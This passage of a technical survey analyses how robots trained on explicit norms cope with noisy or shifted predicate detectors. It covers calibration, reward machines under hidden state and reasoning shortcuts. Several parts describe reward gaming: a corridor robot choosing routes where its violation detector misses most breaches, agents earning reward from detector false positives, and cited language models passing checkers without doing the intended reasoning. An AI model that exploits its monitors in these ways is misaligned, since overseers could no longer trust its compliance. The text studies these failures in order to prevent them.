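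Tuning the detector for recall, so that it misses few pedestrians, makes the car more likely to stop for pedestrians but also more likely to stop when there are none. Tuning it for precision, so that few of its "pedestrian" labels are wrong, has the opposite effect. Neither setting is best for both rules. Slower cars stop more reliably for pedestrians because they check the pavement more times and can recover from an early mistake. However, the model draws each label independently, so it would understate the danger from a pedestrian whom the detector misses at every step.

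### When the predicate becomes rare

Suppose the "near" detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it reports "near" in 95% of the steps where somebody is near, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it gives no report in 95% of the steps where nobody is. The robot moves from a busy day route to a quiet night route. The arithmetic for 10,000 steps on each route is as follows.

| | Somebody near in 20% of steps | Somebody near in 2% of steps |
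|---|---|---|
| Steps with somebody near | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct reports of "near" | 1,900 | 190 |
| False reports of "near" | 400 | 490 |
| Share of reports that are right | 83% | 28% |

The detector is wrong in 5% of steps on both routes, so the trace bound and the robot's incentive to slow down in a given situation don't change. But if a shield slowed the robot at every report, about 83% of the slowdowns would be correct by day and 28% at night.

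If the new frequency is known, engineers can adjust for it by requiring stronger evidence before the detector reports a rare predicate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests such adjustments on CLINC, a collection of written requests to a digital assistant, using a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, precision under the old settings fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data with the exact new frequency restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

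A change in the correct answers was harder to repair. If the inputs look the same as before, such a change can't be detected without new labels. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 only by roughly halving the share of requests answered, and at 10% the recalibrated system answered none. These figures are for requests to an assistant, so they may not carry over to detecting blocked doorways, but the same difficulty would arise if the meaning of "blocking" changed.

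### A bound on the error in a new building

For shifts in general, learning theory offers a bound on the error of a detector trained in one setting and used in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that, leaving out a term for sampling error, reads

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + c

- ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the error rates of detector h in the old and the new building.
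- d(old, new) measures how different the two sets of observations are to detectors of the kind in use. For any two such detectors, compare how often they disagree with each other in the old building and in the new one. The largest gap over all pairs is ½ d.
- c is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single detector of this kind could achieve. The paper calls it λ, which here already stands for the weight of the norm cost.

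The proof compares h with the detector that achieves c. In the new building, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with that detector or where that detector is wrong. The rate of disagreement in the old building is at most the sum of the two detectors' error rates there, and it can rise by at most ½ d in the new building. Adding these up gives the bound.

Engineers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish the old building's images from the new one's. If the classifier can't tell them apart, d is probably small. With finite samples, the bound gains a term that shrinks as the number of images grows.

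The bound allows labels to mean different things in the two buildings, unlike most work on covariate shift, and includes any such difference in c. If the two hospitals' images look alike but the staff would label 10% of them differently, no single detector can match both sets of labels, and c is at least 0.10. The term c matters most for "blocking", but nobody can measure it without labels from the new building.

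The bound also gives only an upper limit on the new error. With an old error of 1%, a ½ d of 15% and a c of 2%, the new error could be as high as 18%, but it may be much lower. The bound counts all errors equally. If the robot blocks a doorway in 1% of steps, a detector that never reports "blocking" has an error rate of only 1% but misses every violation. Ben-David and colleagues also assume that each sample is drawn independently, whereas consecutive images from a robot are nearly identical. They treat the new distribution as fixed, but a robot's actions partly determine what it sees.

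### Policy-induced shift

A policy-induced shift is a change in the distribution of observations caused by the agent's own behaviour. It can happen even when the agent stays in the same building. In *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot has to cross a room full of chairs. A pretrained detector draws boxes around the chairs, and the experimenters enlarge the boxes by a margin chosen from calibration data. The larger boxes change the robot's path, so it sees the chairs from positions that are less common in the calibration data, and the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

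Dixit and colleagues avoid this by choosing a margin that covers the worst error over all the positions they sampled in each calibration room, whatever path the robot takes. In simulations with a margin based on the average error over positions and rooms, the robot missed obstacles more often than permitted at every level tested. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot using the average-based margin hit a chair in half of the trials, while the robot using the worst-case margin was safe in 90%. The changed path doesn't explain all of this gap, because a trial counted as a missed obstacle if the robot misjudged occupied space at any point, and a low average error per position doesn't guarantee a whole trial without such a misjudgment. Still, when the experimenters increased the shift in further simulations, the robot collided more often with the average-based margin, while the worst-case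 margin remained effective.

Learning also causes shift, because every update changes the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, and adds a margin to allow for the difference between the two policies. The shift is worse when the detector supplies the reward, because the agent then gains reward by finding the detector's mistakes.

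For the corridor robot, take λ = 0.2 and two equally long routes to the ward. The detectors miss 5% of violations on the bright route and 60% on the dim one. Speeding past a nurse on the bright route brings an average penalty of 4 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the robot slows down there and loses 0.4 instead. On the dim route the average penalty is only 0.32, so it speeds. Because 0.32 is less than the 0.4 it loses on the bright route, it learns to take the dim route. If it used both routes equally before training, the detectors would have missed 32.5% of violations on average. Under the trained policy they miss 60%, although the detectors and the building are the same.

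Robotics researchers have met this problem in detectors of task success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The reward came from a classifier that judged camera images. With a classifier trained in the ordinary way, the arm failed all ten trials on each task. The full method added images from the arm's own attempts as negative examples, and a person labeled 25 to 75 more images that the classifier rated most likely to be successes. The arm then succeeded in every trial. Exploitation of the classifier's errors may not be the only reason for the earlier failures. In simulation, a correct but sparse reward also failed in most runs on the harder tasks, so the ordinary classifier may have given too little guidance.

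A detector error is worth exploiting when it reports a violation of a norm as compliance. Off-the-shelf VLMs can make a similar mistake by reporting a failed task as a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM was too optimistic when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" reduced false successes on 40 hand-labelled trials. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, rated some attempts too high and others too low. For example, the model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

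Random errors that wrongly reward failure are harmful too. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) randomly changed rewards for a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The arm still learned when they withheld a large share of deserved rewards, but its performance fell sharply as they granted more undeserved ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) likewise found that an agent did worse with a reward model that produced false positives than with no such model. These results don't carry over directly to norms. In a reaching task most steps are failures, so even a low rate of undeserved rewards can make them outnumber the deserved ones. A robot in a corridor mostly complies, so the same error rates could easily produce more false alarms than missed violations.

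The usual remedy also needs changing. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, can add every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure. For a norm, this would label all of the robot's conduct as violations when most of it is compliant, so somebody has to check which steps actually violate the norm. *RecoveryChaining* (2024) takes a more suitable approach. It keeps retraining its success classifiers on data from the current policy and uses them only while their precision is at least 0.95.

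### When the explicit rule still wins

Since an end-to-end norm cost can fail in the new building too, the explicit rule only has to do less harm through wrong verdicts than the penalty network does:

w_m M_rule + w_f F_rule < w_m M_net + w_f F_net

M is the expected number of missed violations per run and F is the expected number of false alarms per run, both in the new building. The weights w_m and w_f measure how bad a missed violation and a false alarm are for the hospital. M_rule and F_rule are the values for the policy trained on the explicit rule, and M_net and F_net are the values for the policy trained on the network. They are separate because each policy will find different errors. The two sides are equal at the break-even point.

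If the weights are equal, the union bound gives a simpler check. The rule's error rate per step is at most the sum of its predicates' error rates. Suppose "near" is wrong in 4% of steps and "slow" in 0.1%. The speed rule is then wrong in at most 4.1% of steps, so it beats a network that is wrong in 9%. The check is inconclusive against a network that is wrong in 3%. Many errors about "near" happen while the robot is already slow and don't change the result, so the rule's actual error rate could be below 3%. For a rule with ten predicates, each wrong in 2% of steps, the sum is 20%, and a network that learned the penalty as a whole might well do better.

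Even below break-even, the explicit rule is easier to repair if only one detector is faulty. Suppose "near" fails in dim light while the other detectors still work. The engineers can photograph the dim corridors, record whether anybody was within 1.5 metres, and retrain that detector alone. If somebody is near in 8 steps out of 20, they can collect 200 positive examples in about 500 steps. Retraining the penalty network directly requires examples of violations. If the robot speeds past someone in one step out of 500, collecting 200 violations takes about 100,000 steps. The engineers could instead label "near", combine it with the robot's speed and compute the violations for the network, but then they would be using the explicit rule to produce the network's training labels.

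The old labels are still useful for the repair. Ben-David and colleagues show that when a detector is trained on a weighted mixture of old and new labels, the error bound for the best mixture is at least as good as the bound for using only the new ones. The best weight depends on how many labels there are of each kind and how much the two buildings differ.

After the repair, the engineers can freeze the system and test it on whole runs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) tests learned formulas with a statistical argument that also applies to detected verdicts. If the detected verdicts on P fresh, independent runs all agree with the true ones, then with confidence 1 − δ the rate of disagreement is at most ln(1/δ)/P. At 95% confidence, 60 runs without a disagreement put the rate below 5%, and 300 put it at about 1% or less. The runs have to come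 from the policy that will go into service. If the robot learns again from the repaired detector, its policy may change and the engineers will need new runs.

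## Controlled experiments with noisy predicate labels

In a simulator, experimenters know every true label and can control how often the agent receives a wrong one. This lets them isolate the effect of wrong labels on the agent's behaviour, which would be very hard in a real setting such as a hospital corridor. Besides following the rule a little less well, some agents with noisy labels acquire odd habits, such as reversing past a traffic light. The habit depends on how the agent keeps track of its reward machine's state.

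### Acting without the true labels

Li and colleagues formulate this problem in general terms. Their agent is given the reward machine but only the detector's output, not the true labels. During training, the agent still receives the rewards that the machine would issue on the true labels, but these rewards stop after training. For the corridor robot, this would be like having a supervisor who penalises real violations during training and then leaves.

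The paper proves that this setting is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, but the agent receives observations instead of the state.

1. Take as the state the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the reward machine. Each move of the environment fixes the true label, and the label and u together fix the machine's next state and the reward. The pair therefore contains everything that matters for the future, and the agent sees only an observation of s.
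2. The detector computes its output from the history of observations and actions. For any policy that uses this output, there is therefore another policy that uses only the history and behaves identically.

It follows that the choice of detector does not change the best possible behaviour. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn.

Access to the true labels, by contrast, can help a great deal when part of the state is hidden, though the labels add no information if the agent can see the whole state. In the paper's counterexample, a fair coin flip sets the hidden state to one of two values, and it never changes. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, the other gives a reward of 1 in the second, and every observation is the same. Without labels, the agent can only guess and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step, whereas with labels it knows the state after one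 step and can get a reward of 1 on every step after that.

A nurse completely hidden behind an open door is like the coin. If no image shows any sign of her, a detector cannot recover the true label and can at best report the right probability that somebody is there.

### Three ways to track a reward machine

Because the right action depends heavily on the reward machine's state, Li and colleagues split the agent into two parts. One estimates that state, and the other chooses actions using the estimate and the history. They compare three ways of making the estimate.

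In the **Naive** method, the detector gives a yes-or-no answer for each proposition, and the agent feeds these answers into the reward machine as if they were true. The agent always estimates a single reward machine state.

In **Independent Belief Updating (IBU)**, the detector gives a probability for each possible label. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step by weighing all possible labels and previous states. Pannacci and colleagues do the same update when they train their grounder.

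In **Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM)**, the detector estimates the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history, skipping the propositions. The detector can be a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, trained on histories paired with the true machine states.

The paper's running example is a mining robot on a small grid. It has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, and it earns a reward of 1 for doing so. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which looks similar and is worthless. The robot can't tell the two apart, but it has a fixed estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. One of the pyrite cells has an estimate of 0.6.

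A Naive robot treats any value of 0.5 or higher as gold. It digs at the 0.6 cell, becomes certain that it has gold, and takes pyrite to the depot.

An IBU robot makes a different mistake. After it digs at a cell with an estimate of 0.3, its belief that it has obtained gold is 0.3, which is correct. If it digs there again, the update treats the second dig as an independent 30% chance, so the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. After k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k.

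| Digs at the same cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBU's belief that it has gold | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Correct belief | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because digging again does not change whether the cell contains gold. The detector's errors at one cell are completely correlated, but IBU's update assumes they are independent. In this small example, TDM corrects this by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs at a cell, and is otherwise identical to IBU.

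### What each method can represent

Li and colleagues test whether a better detector could fix these faults, using a property they call consistency. A method is consistent if some ideal detector would let it produce exactly the right probabilities for every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent can see the whole state, because an ideal detector could then report the true labels. When part of the state is hidden, only TDM is consistent.

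A counterexample for Naive is a case where the right belief is 50% for each of two machine states. Naive can't express this belief because it always names one state.

IBU fails for a subtler reason. It cannot use later evidence to take back an earlier conclusion. Under the disinfection rule, suppose the corridor robot leaves a room that has a 50% chance of being an isolation room. IBU correctly gives "contaminated" a probability of 0.5. The robot then reads the sign on the door and learns that the room was an ordinary one, so the right probability is now zero. But IBU can only move probability along the machine's arrows, and the only arrow from "contaminated" back to "clean" is disinfection, so the belief stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector reports.

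The three methods differ only for rules that need memory, so the choice between them doesn't affect the robot's two original rules. But a supervisor's program that records whether the robot has broken the speed rule during a run has two states, and IBU would raise the program's estimated probability of a violation with every ambiguous image of the same coat stand.

### Reversing past the light, waiting in the foyer

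Li and colleagues trained agents in the mining grid and in three larger simulations.

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to fetch a package and then returns home. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty, but only when it gets home. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light while reversing.
- In Kitchen, the agent starts in the foyer of a house and earns 1 for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are all dealt with. Each chore starts out already done with probability 1/3, and the agent can't see which until it enters the kitchen.
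- In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

For each of the three larger simulations, the experimenters ran a random policy for 2,000 episodes and trained the detectors on the resulting data with true labels. They added two comparison agents. The "oracle" receives the true labels, and the "memory-only" agent has a recurrent network but no access to the reward machine's structure.

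TDM came close to the oracle in learning speed and final return in every environment. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the environment.

| | Mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | reverses through the intersection, even on red | enters and does the chores |
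| IBU | digs repeatedly at the same cells | waits for green | wanders about outside the kitchen |
| TDM | digs at several different cells | waits for green | enters and does the chores |

The Naive agent in Traffic Light comes closest in these experiments to a robot breaking a norm. When it reverses through the intersection, it has to guess the colour of the light. The chance of red is usually below 50%, and the method turns this into a definite "no violation". The agent received the true penalties in training, but only on reaching home, and the machine state it was tracking did not show that it had incurred one. A corridor robot with the same design could learn to back out of isolation rooms with its camera pointing away from the sign.

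In Kitchen, the belief-updating agent stays outside because its belief that the chores are done rises as it waits. At each step it gives every chore a 1/3 chance of being done and treats this as new evidence. After ten steps, its belief for each chore is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, and its belief that all three are done is about 95%. The true chance that all three were done from the start is 1 in 27.

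The Naive agent does well in Kitchen although its estimate there is wrong too. It rounds 1/3 down to "not done", so it goes in to look and sees what needs doing. The same rounding hides a violation in Traffic Light. An engineer who has to use yes-or-no answers might therefore choose the default for each predicate based on its consequences. A robot that assumes it is contaminated unless it has good evidence otherwise would waste some disinfectant but break the rule less often.

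The result was more encouraging in Colour Matching, where all three methods learned the task even though Naive and IBU tracked the machine's state poorly on test runs by a random policy. Their detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. Li and colleagues think the agents removed this uncertainty by driving closer. An agent with room to stay clear of the boundary can therefore reduce the boundary problem that limited the grounder in FlatWorld. For a prohibition, the equivalent would be to slow down at 2 metres from a person instead of 1.5. The agents in Colour Matching could learn to drive closer because they trained on true rewards.

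### What the best method gives up

TDM is harder to transfer to new rules than Naive and IBU because its detector estimates the states of one particular reward machine. When the hospital adds a rule, the engineers need a new detector, trained on histories with the true states of the new machine. Naive and IBU can use the same proposition detectors with any rule that mentions those propositions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TDM depends on a task-specific model, and that data for it may be scarce for transitions the machine rarely makes, which would include those triggered by rare violations.

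The loss may be partial. In Colour Matching, the TDM network first predicts the propositions and then combines them with the history to estimate the machine's state, so if the rule changes, engineers could probably keep the first stage and retrain only the second.

A general-purpose model is easiest to use with Naive and IBU, since it can answer questions about single propositions. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training it for the task. They gave it rendered pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the red triangle that marks the agent. On 100 test episodes, Naive and IBU inferred machine states from its answers nearly as accurately as from the outputs of purpose-trained detectors, and much more accurately than from those of networks with random weights.

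This was an easy test of perception because the question concerned one flat colour in a clean drawing. The experimenters measured only how well the answers tracked the machine along episodes from a random policy, and they did not train an agent to drive with GPT-4o as its detector. A predicate such as "blocking" is harder to detect, because it depends on where the robot stands in relation to the door and on who has to get through, so GPT-4o's success with coloured cells is only weak evidence that it could detect a blocked doorway.

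### Learning the rule from noisy labels

Li and colleagues give their agents the correct reward machine. In Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, the agent has to learn the machine as well, as a robot would have to if staff told it only whether each run had gone well.

1. Each proposition has a sensor with a known sensitivity and specificity. The agent combines the sensor's report with the base rate of the proposition to get the probability that the proposition is true.
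2. After an episode, a program draws ten possible versions of what happened, deciding each proposition at each step by a coin weighted with its probability.
3. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, searches for a compact machine that agrees with as many of these versions as possible. Each version has a weight, so ILASP can ignore rare ones that are probably due to noise.
4. The agent learns a policy that takes in its observation and a belief over the machine's states, which it updates in the same way as IBU.
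5. If the machine's predictions of how episodes end become too poor, ILASP learns a new one.

The sensor model comes from the group's earlier paper, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024). Both versions assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parać and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could supply this information.

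The experiments use three levels of "sensor confidence", 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. This is the probability that a proposition is true when its sensor reports it, so a confidence of 0.8 implies much less noise than an error rate of 20% per step. One of the paper's grids has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines. If the coffee sensor has equal sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate is two in 108, a confidence of 0.8 requires both to be about 99.5%. Even a sensor that is right 99% of the time would reach a confidence of only 0.65. The same effect made most reports of "near" wrong on the quiet night route.

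OfficeWorld is a grid in which the agent fetches coffee for the office, fetches both coffee and mail, or visits four locations A, B, C and D in order. In all three tasks it must not step on a decoration. In the main experiments, the only noisy sensors were the coffee sensor in the first task, the coffee and mail sensors in the second, and the sensor for location A in the third. Prob-IRM solved the two delivery tasks at all three confidence levels (1.0, 0.9 and 0.8), performing about as well as an agent with a handcrafted machine, though it took longer to learn. In the four-location task, it succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8 because of one difficult random seed.

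ISA, an earlier method that learns the machine as if every label were correct, did well on these tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. On the four locations, it failed to converge with noisy sensors. An agent with a recurrent network and no machine failed all three tasks, even with perfect sensors.

The pattern was similar in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, with two exceptions. The recurrent agent eventually solved one of the three tasks, and it made slower progress than Prob-IRM on another. On the hardest task, ISA failed even without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training set-up, which gave ISA so many examples at once that it ran out of time, so this failure is not evidence about noise.

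### Longer rules and more noise

Parac and colleagues then varied how many locations the agent had to visit, with all sensors at a confidence of 0.8. Agents performed well on sequences of up to three locations, began to do worse at four, and did drastically worse at five. The researchers argue that this happens because the chance of recording a successful episode without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each true visit survives step 2 with probability 0.8, a version of the episode contains all the visits 51% of the time for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline is fairly gradual, so the sharp drop in performance at five probably has other causes too, such as false reports between visits and the larger number of machines ILASP has to search.

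Another test used the coffee task with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors. Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handcrafted machine, even though that machine describes the task correctly. The handcrafted machine has an arrow straight from "nothing yet" to "done" for the case where the agent finds coffee and the office together. Because the coffee and office sensors are both noisy, a little probability moves along this arrow at every step. An episode ends once the agent's belief that it is over reaches 0.5, so agents with the handcrafted machine may have stopped too early. The machine that ILASP learned let less probability through.

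The most accurate statement of a rule is not always the best one to run on faulty detectors. Engineers who move a rule to a building with worse detectors may want to leave the rule unchanged but have the robot require more evidence before the machine changes state.

In the experiment that came closest to using a real detector, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Over ten runs, the average was 0.94 for coffee, 0.95 for mail, 0.72 for the office, and 0.59 for the decorations. The decoration score ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 between runs. With these classifiers, Prob-IRM and the agent with the handcrafted machine both ended up performing suboptimally, and Prob-IRM was only slightly worse.

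The decorations are the cells the agent must not enter, so the detector for the task's only prohibition was the weakest of the eight. The paper gives no reason, but the two lowest scores were for the two kinds of cell that can end an episode of the coffee task, so the random policy may have provided few examples of them. If so, the corridor robot would have the same difficulty, because a supervisor would stop a run as soon as something went badly wrong.

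### Thresholds and repeated readings

The simplest way to use a probability is to treat a proposition as true whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. Parac and colleagues tried this on the coffee task with a sensor confidence of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent learned nothing useful because the program rejected every report as below the threshold.

The result follows almost entirely from arithmetic, but it shows how abruptly a threshold can stop working in a new place. With the "near" detector from the two hospital routes, a report is right 83% of the time by day and 28% at night. A robot that computes these probabilities correctly and applies a threshold of 0.7 accepts every report by day and none at night. A robot that keeps using the daytime figure at night still accepts every report, though most are false. Belief updating avoids this abrupt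 change, but it also needs the right base rate.

Prob-IRM's belief updating has the flaw that Li and colleagues found in IBU. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stands on the same cell for three steps, and its coffee sensor reports a 0.65 probability of coffee each time. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues admit the flaw and report that it made little practical difference in their experiments.

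Whether that would hold for a camera depends on whether its errors are independent. If a sensor's errors are independent at each step, three reports in a row are strong evidence, and a rising belief is reasonable. But a camera that mistakes a coat stand for a person will keep doing so for as long as the robot looks at it from the same place. TDM's remedy is a detector that learns how errors are correlated over time, but training it requires true labels, and Parac and colleagues designed their method for cases where none are available.

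They also describe a failure unrelated to noise. If the agent can only reach the office by passing the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns a reward machine that includes the office but not the coffee. The same could happen to a robot that learns the disinfection rule in a hospital where the only exit from the isolation wing is through a disinfection lock. The learned rule would omit disinfection, and in a hospital without the lock the robot would go straight from an isolation room to a ward.

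### Agents that gain from a detector's mistakes

In Li and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels misled the agents but could not earn them reward, because the training rewards were true. Prob-IRM instead computes reward from the agent's own belief, as the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. An agent trained this way could in principle earn reward by standing still where a sensor wrongly reports the goal. A penalty for violating a norm could be exploited in the same way if it comes from an unreliable detector.

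Experiments with learned rewards show how damaging some of these mistakes are. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested simulated reward models with different faults. One gave false positives but followed the order of the instructions. Another also rewarded later instructions when the agent had not carried out the earlier ones, which trapped the agent in a cycle of useless actions. Real reward models built on VLMs also gave false positives, assigning high rewards to pairs of behaviour and instruction that the experimenters had manipulated.

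An explicit rule protects against mistakes about order if the labels are right. A reward machine for "disinfect, then enter the ward" gives no reward for doing these in reverse order, whereas a model that scores the whole video might reward it. But the reward machine does not correct a detector that registers disinfection when the robot has only rolled past the dispenser.

Even capable VLMs make such errors while an agent is learning from them. The scoring mistakes that *RoboReward* found in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also occurred during reinforcement learning on real robots, and the paper describes such mistakes as easy for a person to catch. The threshold in *VLAW*, like those in OfficeWorld, may suit one model and set of tasks but be wrong for another.

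*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a related case in which language models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produced answers that passed an automatic checker without doing the intended reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from tampering, where a model overwrites the tests that score it. These models left the checker unchanged and exploited assumptions built into it about correct answers. A robot that learned where its "near" detector fails would likewise leave the detector unchanged. The comparison is limited because a text checker does not have to interpret camera images from dim corridors.

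These experiments measure task success. They do not test whether an agent will seek out places where a detector misses norm violations, as the corridor robot does in the calculation with the bright and dim routes. A simulated test of this would need little more than a grid with two routes that have different miss rates.

### Noise that appears after training

In most of these experiments, the noise was the same in training and in use. Parac and colleagues trained and tested their agents with sensors of the same confidence, so the agents could adapt to the sensors' errors. Li and colleagues went further in Traffic Light and Kitchen, where they kept tuning the detectors on data from the current policy to show that hidden information is hard to handle even with almost unlimited data and no distribution shift. Their results in those two environments therefore do not cover a move to a new building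 or the shift that the policy itself causes.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds with perfect labels and a correct handcrafted reward machine, until every agent succeeded every time. They then tested each agent with corrupted labels for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps. At a noise level of 10%, for example, the program had a 10% chance of altering each label, either by removing one of its propositions or by replacing that proposition with a random one.

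In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room, sometimes with an arrow, indicates which symbol to fetch and from which room. The table shows the average success rates.

| Noise level in use | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
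| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps. At a noise level of 1%, up to 30% of such episodes would contain at least one altered label, but fewer than 2% of episodes failed. Most single errors did no harm, so the union bound would have greatly overestimated the failure rate.

When a labelling error did affect an episode, the agent usually failed to recover. Even at 30% noise, successful episodes took only 41 steps on average, while every failed episode ran for all 500. Agents that could recover from errors would probably have had more slow successes. Apparently, a wrong label sometimes left the machine in a state from which the trained policy never found the cookie. The policies were trained only on correct labels, so learning to recheck a room would have had no benefit.

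Failures in SymbolWorld had a different cause. In every one, the agent fetched the wrong symbol. According to Nodari and Cerutti, this can happen when noise replaces one valid instruction with another as the agent first reads it. The machine then moves to the wrong task, and the agent will fail even without further noise. They call this a critical issue for real deployments. It was rare because a random alteration has to hit the right label at the right time and turn it into another valid instruction.

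Under random noise, a detector that misreads a club as a spade will probably read it correctly at the next step. In a new building, different lighting could make the detector read every club as a spade. The agent would then fetch the wrong symbol whenever the instruction is a club, although the detector's error rate over all labels might be quite low. SymbolWorld's 97% at a noise level of 30% is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents would perform under an appearance shift.

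## When the rule is satisfied but the predicates are learned wrongly

Even without noise, a detector can make the same mistake every time if its training never penalised it. This is a risk when engineers have no labels for the predicates and train the detector only on whether the rule's output was right, as Pannacci and colleagues did with their grounder.

Researchers call this combination of a neural detector and a fixed rule a neuro-symbolic predictor. Because it is trained only to get the rule's answers right, it can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong meanings to the predicates but still produces the right answers.

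### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the car goes when there is neither, and its training images cover all four combinations. The network could learn a "red light" predicate that holds whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a "pedestrian" predicate that never holds.

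| Scene | Correct action | Learned "pedestrian" | Learned "red light" | Car's action | Correct action in an emergency | Car's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | false | false | go | go | go |
| red light only | stop | false | true | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | false | true | stop | stop | **go** |
| both | stop | false | true | stop | stop | **go** |

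The car gets all four cases right under the original rule, so more images of the same kind would not correct the learned predicates. The engineers then put the trained network into an ambulance and change the rule to "in an emergency, go unless there is a pedestrian". The learned "pedestrian" predicate is always false, so the ambulance drives on in every case, including the two with a pedestrian in the road.

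The roads, lighting and pedestrians all look the same as in training. Only the rule has changed, and explicit norms are supposed to be good at reuse under new rules.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), explains why engineers can easily overlook this mistake. In ordinary logic programming, the programmer decides what a symbol means, so people assume that a symbol named "pedestrian" means pedestrian, but in a trained network the name doesn't guarantee the meaning. The mistake also undermines two other benefits of explicit rules, explanation and formal verification. If a car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation it produced would be a red light. And an engineer could formally prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" holds, but the proof would be useless because the learned predicate never holds.

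### Counting the unintended solutions

Marconato and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a predicate detector that fits the training answers as well as any detector of its kind can, but whose predicate probabilities differ from the true ones. The first condition rules out undertrained detectors, since more training would improve their fit.

To count shortcuts, write g for the true values of all the predicates in a scene and c for the values the detector reports. A detector that always reports the same values for the same situation amounts to a map α from g to c. Let β(c) be the rule's answer when it receives the values c. The number of solutions that fit the training data perfectly is then

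number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

One of the solutions is always the intended one, α(g) = g, and all the others are shortcuts. The formula requires that every image determine the true predicate values and that the rule give exactly one answer for each combination of values. The first requirement fails when a nurse is completely hidden behind a door.

In the driving example, one situation calls for "go" and three call for "stop". To always produce the right answer, a detector must map the "go" situation to itself, but it can map each "stop" situation to any of the three. This allows 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One identifies every situation correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Only three of those shortcuts also give the right action in every emergency.

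Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine the count: the rule, the combinations that occur in the training data, the training objective, and the architecture of the detector. The table applies their formulas to the car, changing one factor at a time.

| Training | Solutions, including the intended one |
|---|---|
| Stop rule, all four situations | 27 |
| No images of a pedestrian without a red light | 36 |
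| Network must also be able to reconstruct the image | 6 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" in every image | 4 |
| Labels for "red light" in every image | 4 |
| Stop rule and emergency rule together | 4 |
| Each predicate can depend only on its own object | 1 |

Labels for "pedestrian" and labels for "red light" leave the same number of solutions, but those left by the "red light" labels can be more dangerous. With only "red light" labeled, the detector may still miss every pedestrian who stands at a red light. If "pedestrian" is labeled instead, the detector can only misjudge the red light when a pedestrian is present, and the ambulance always brakes for people.

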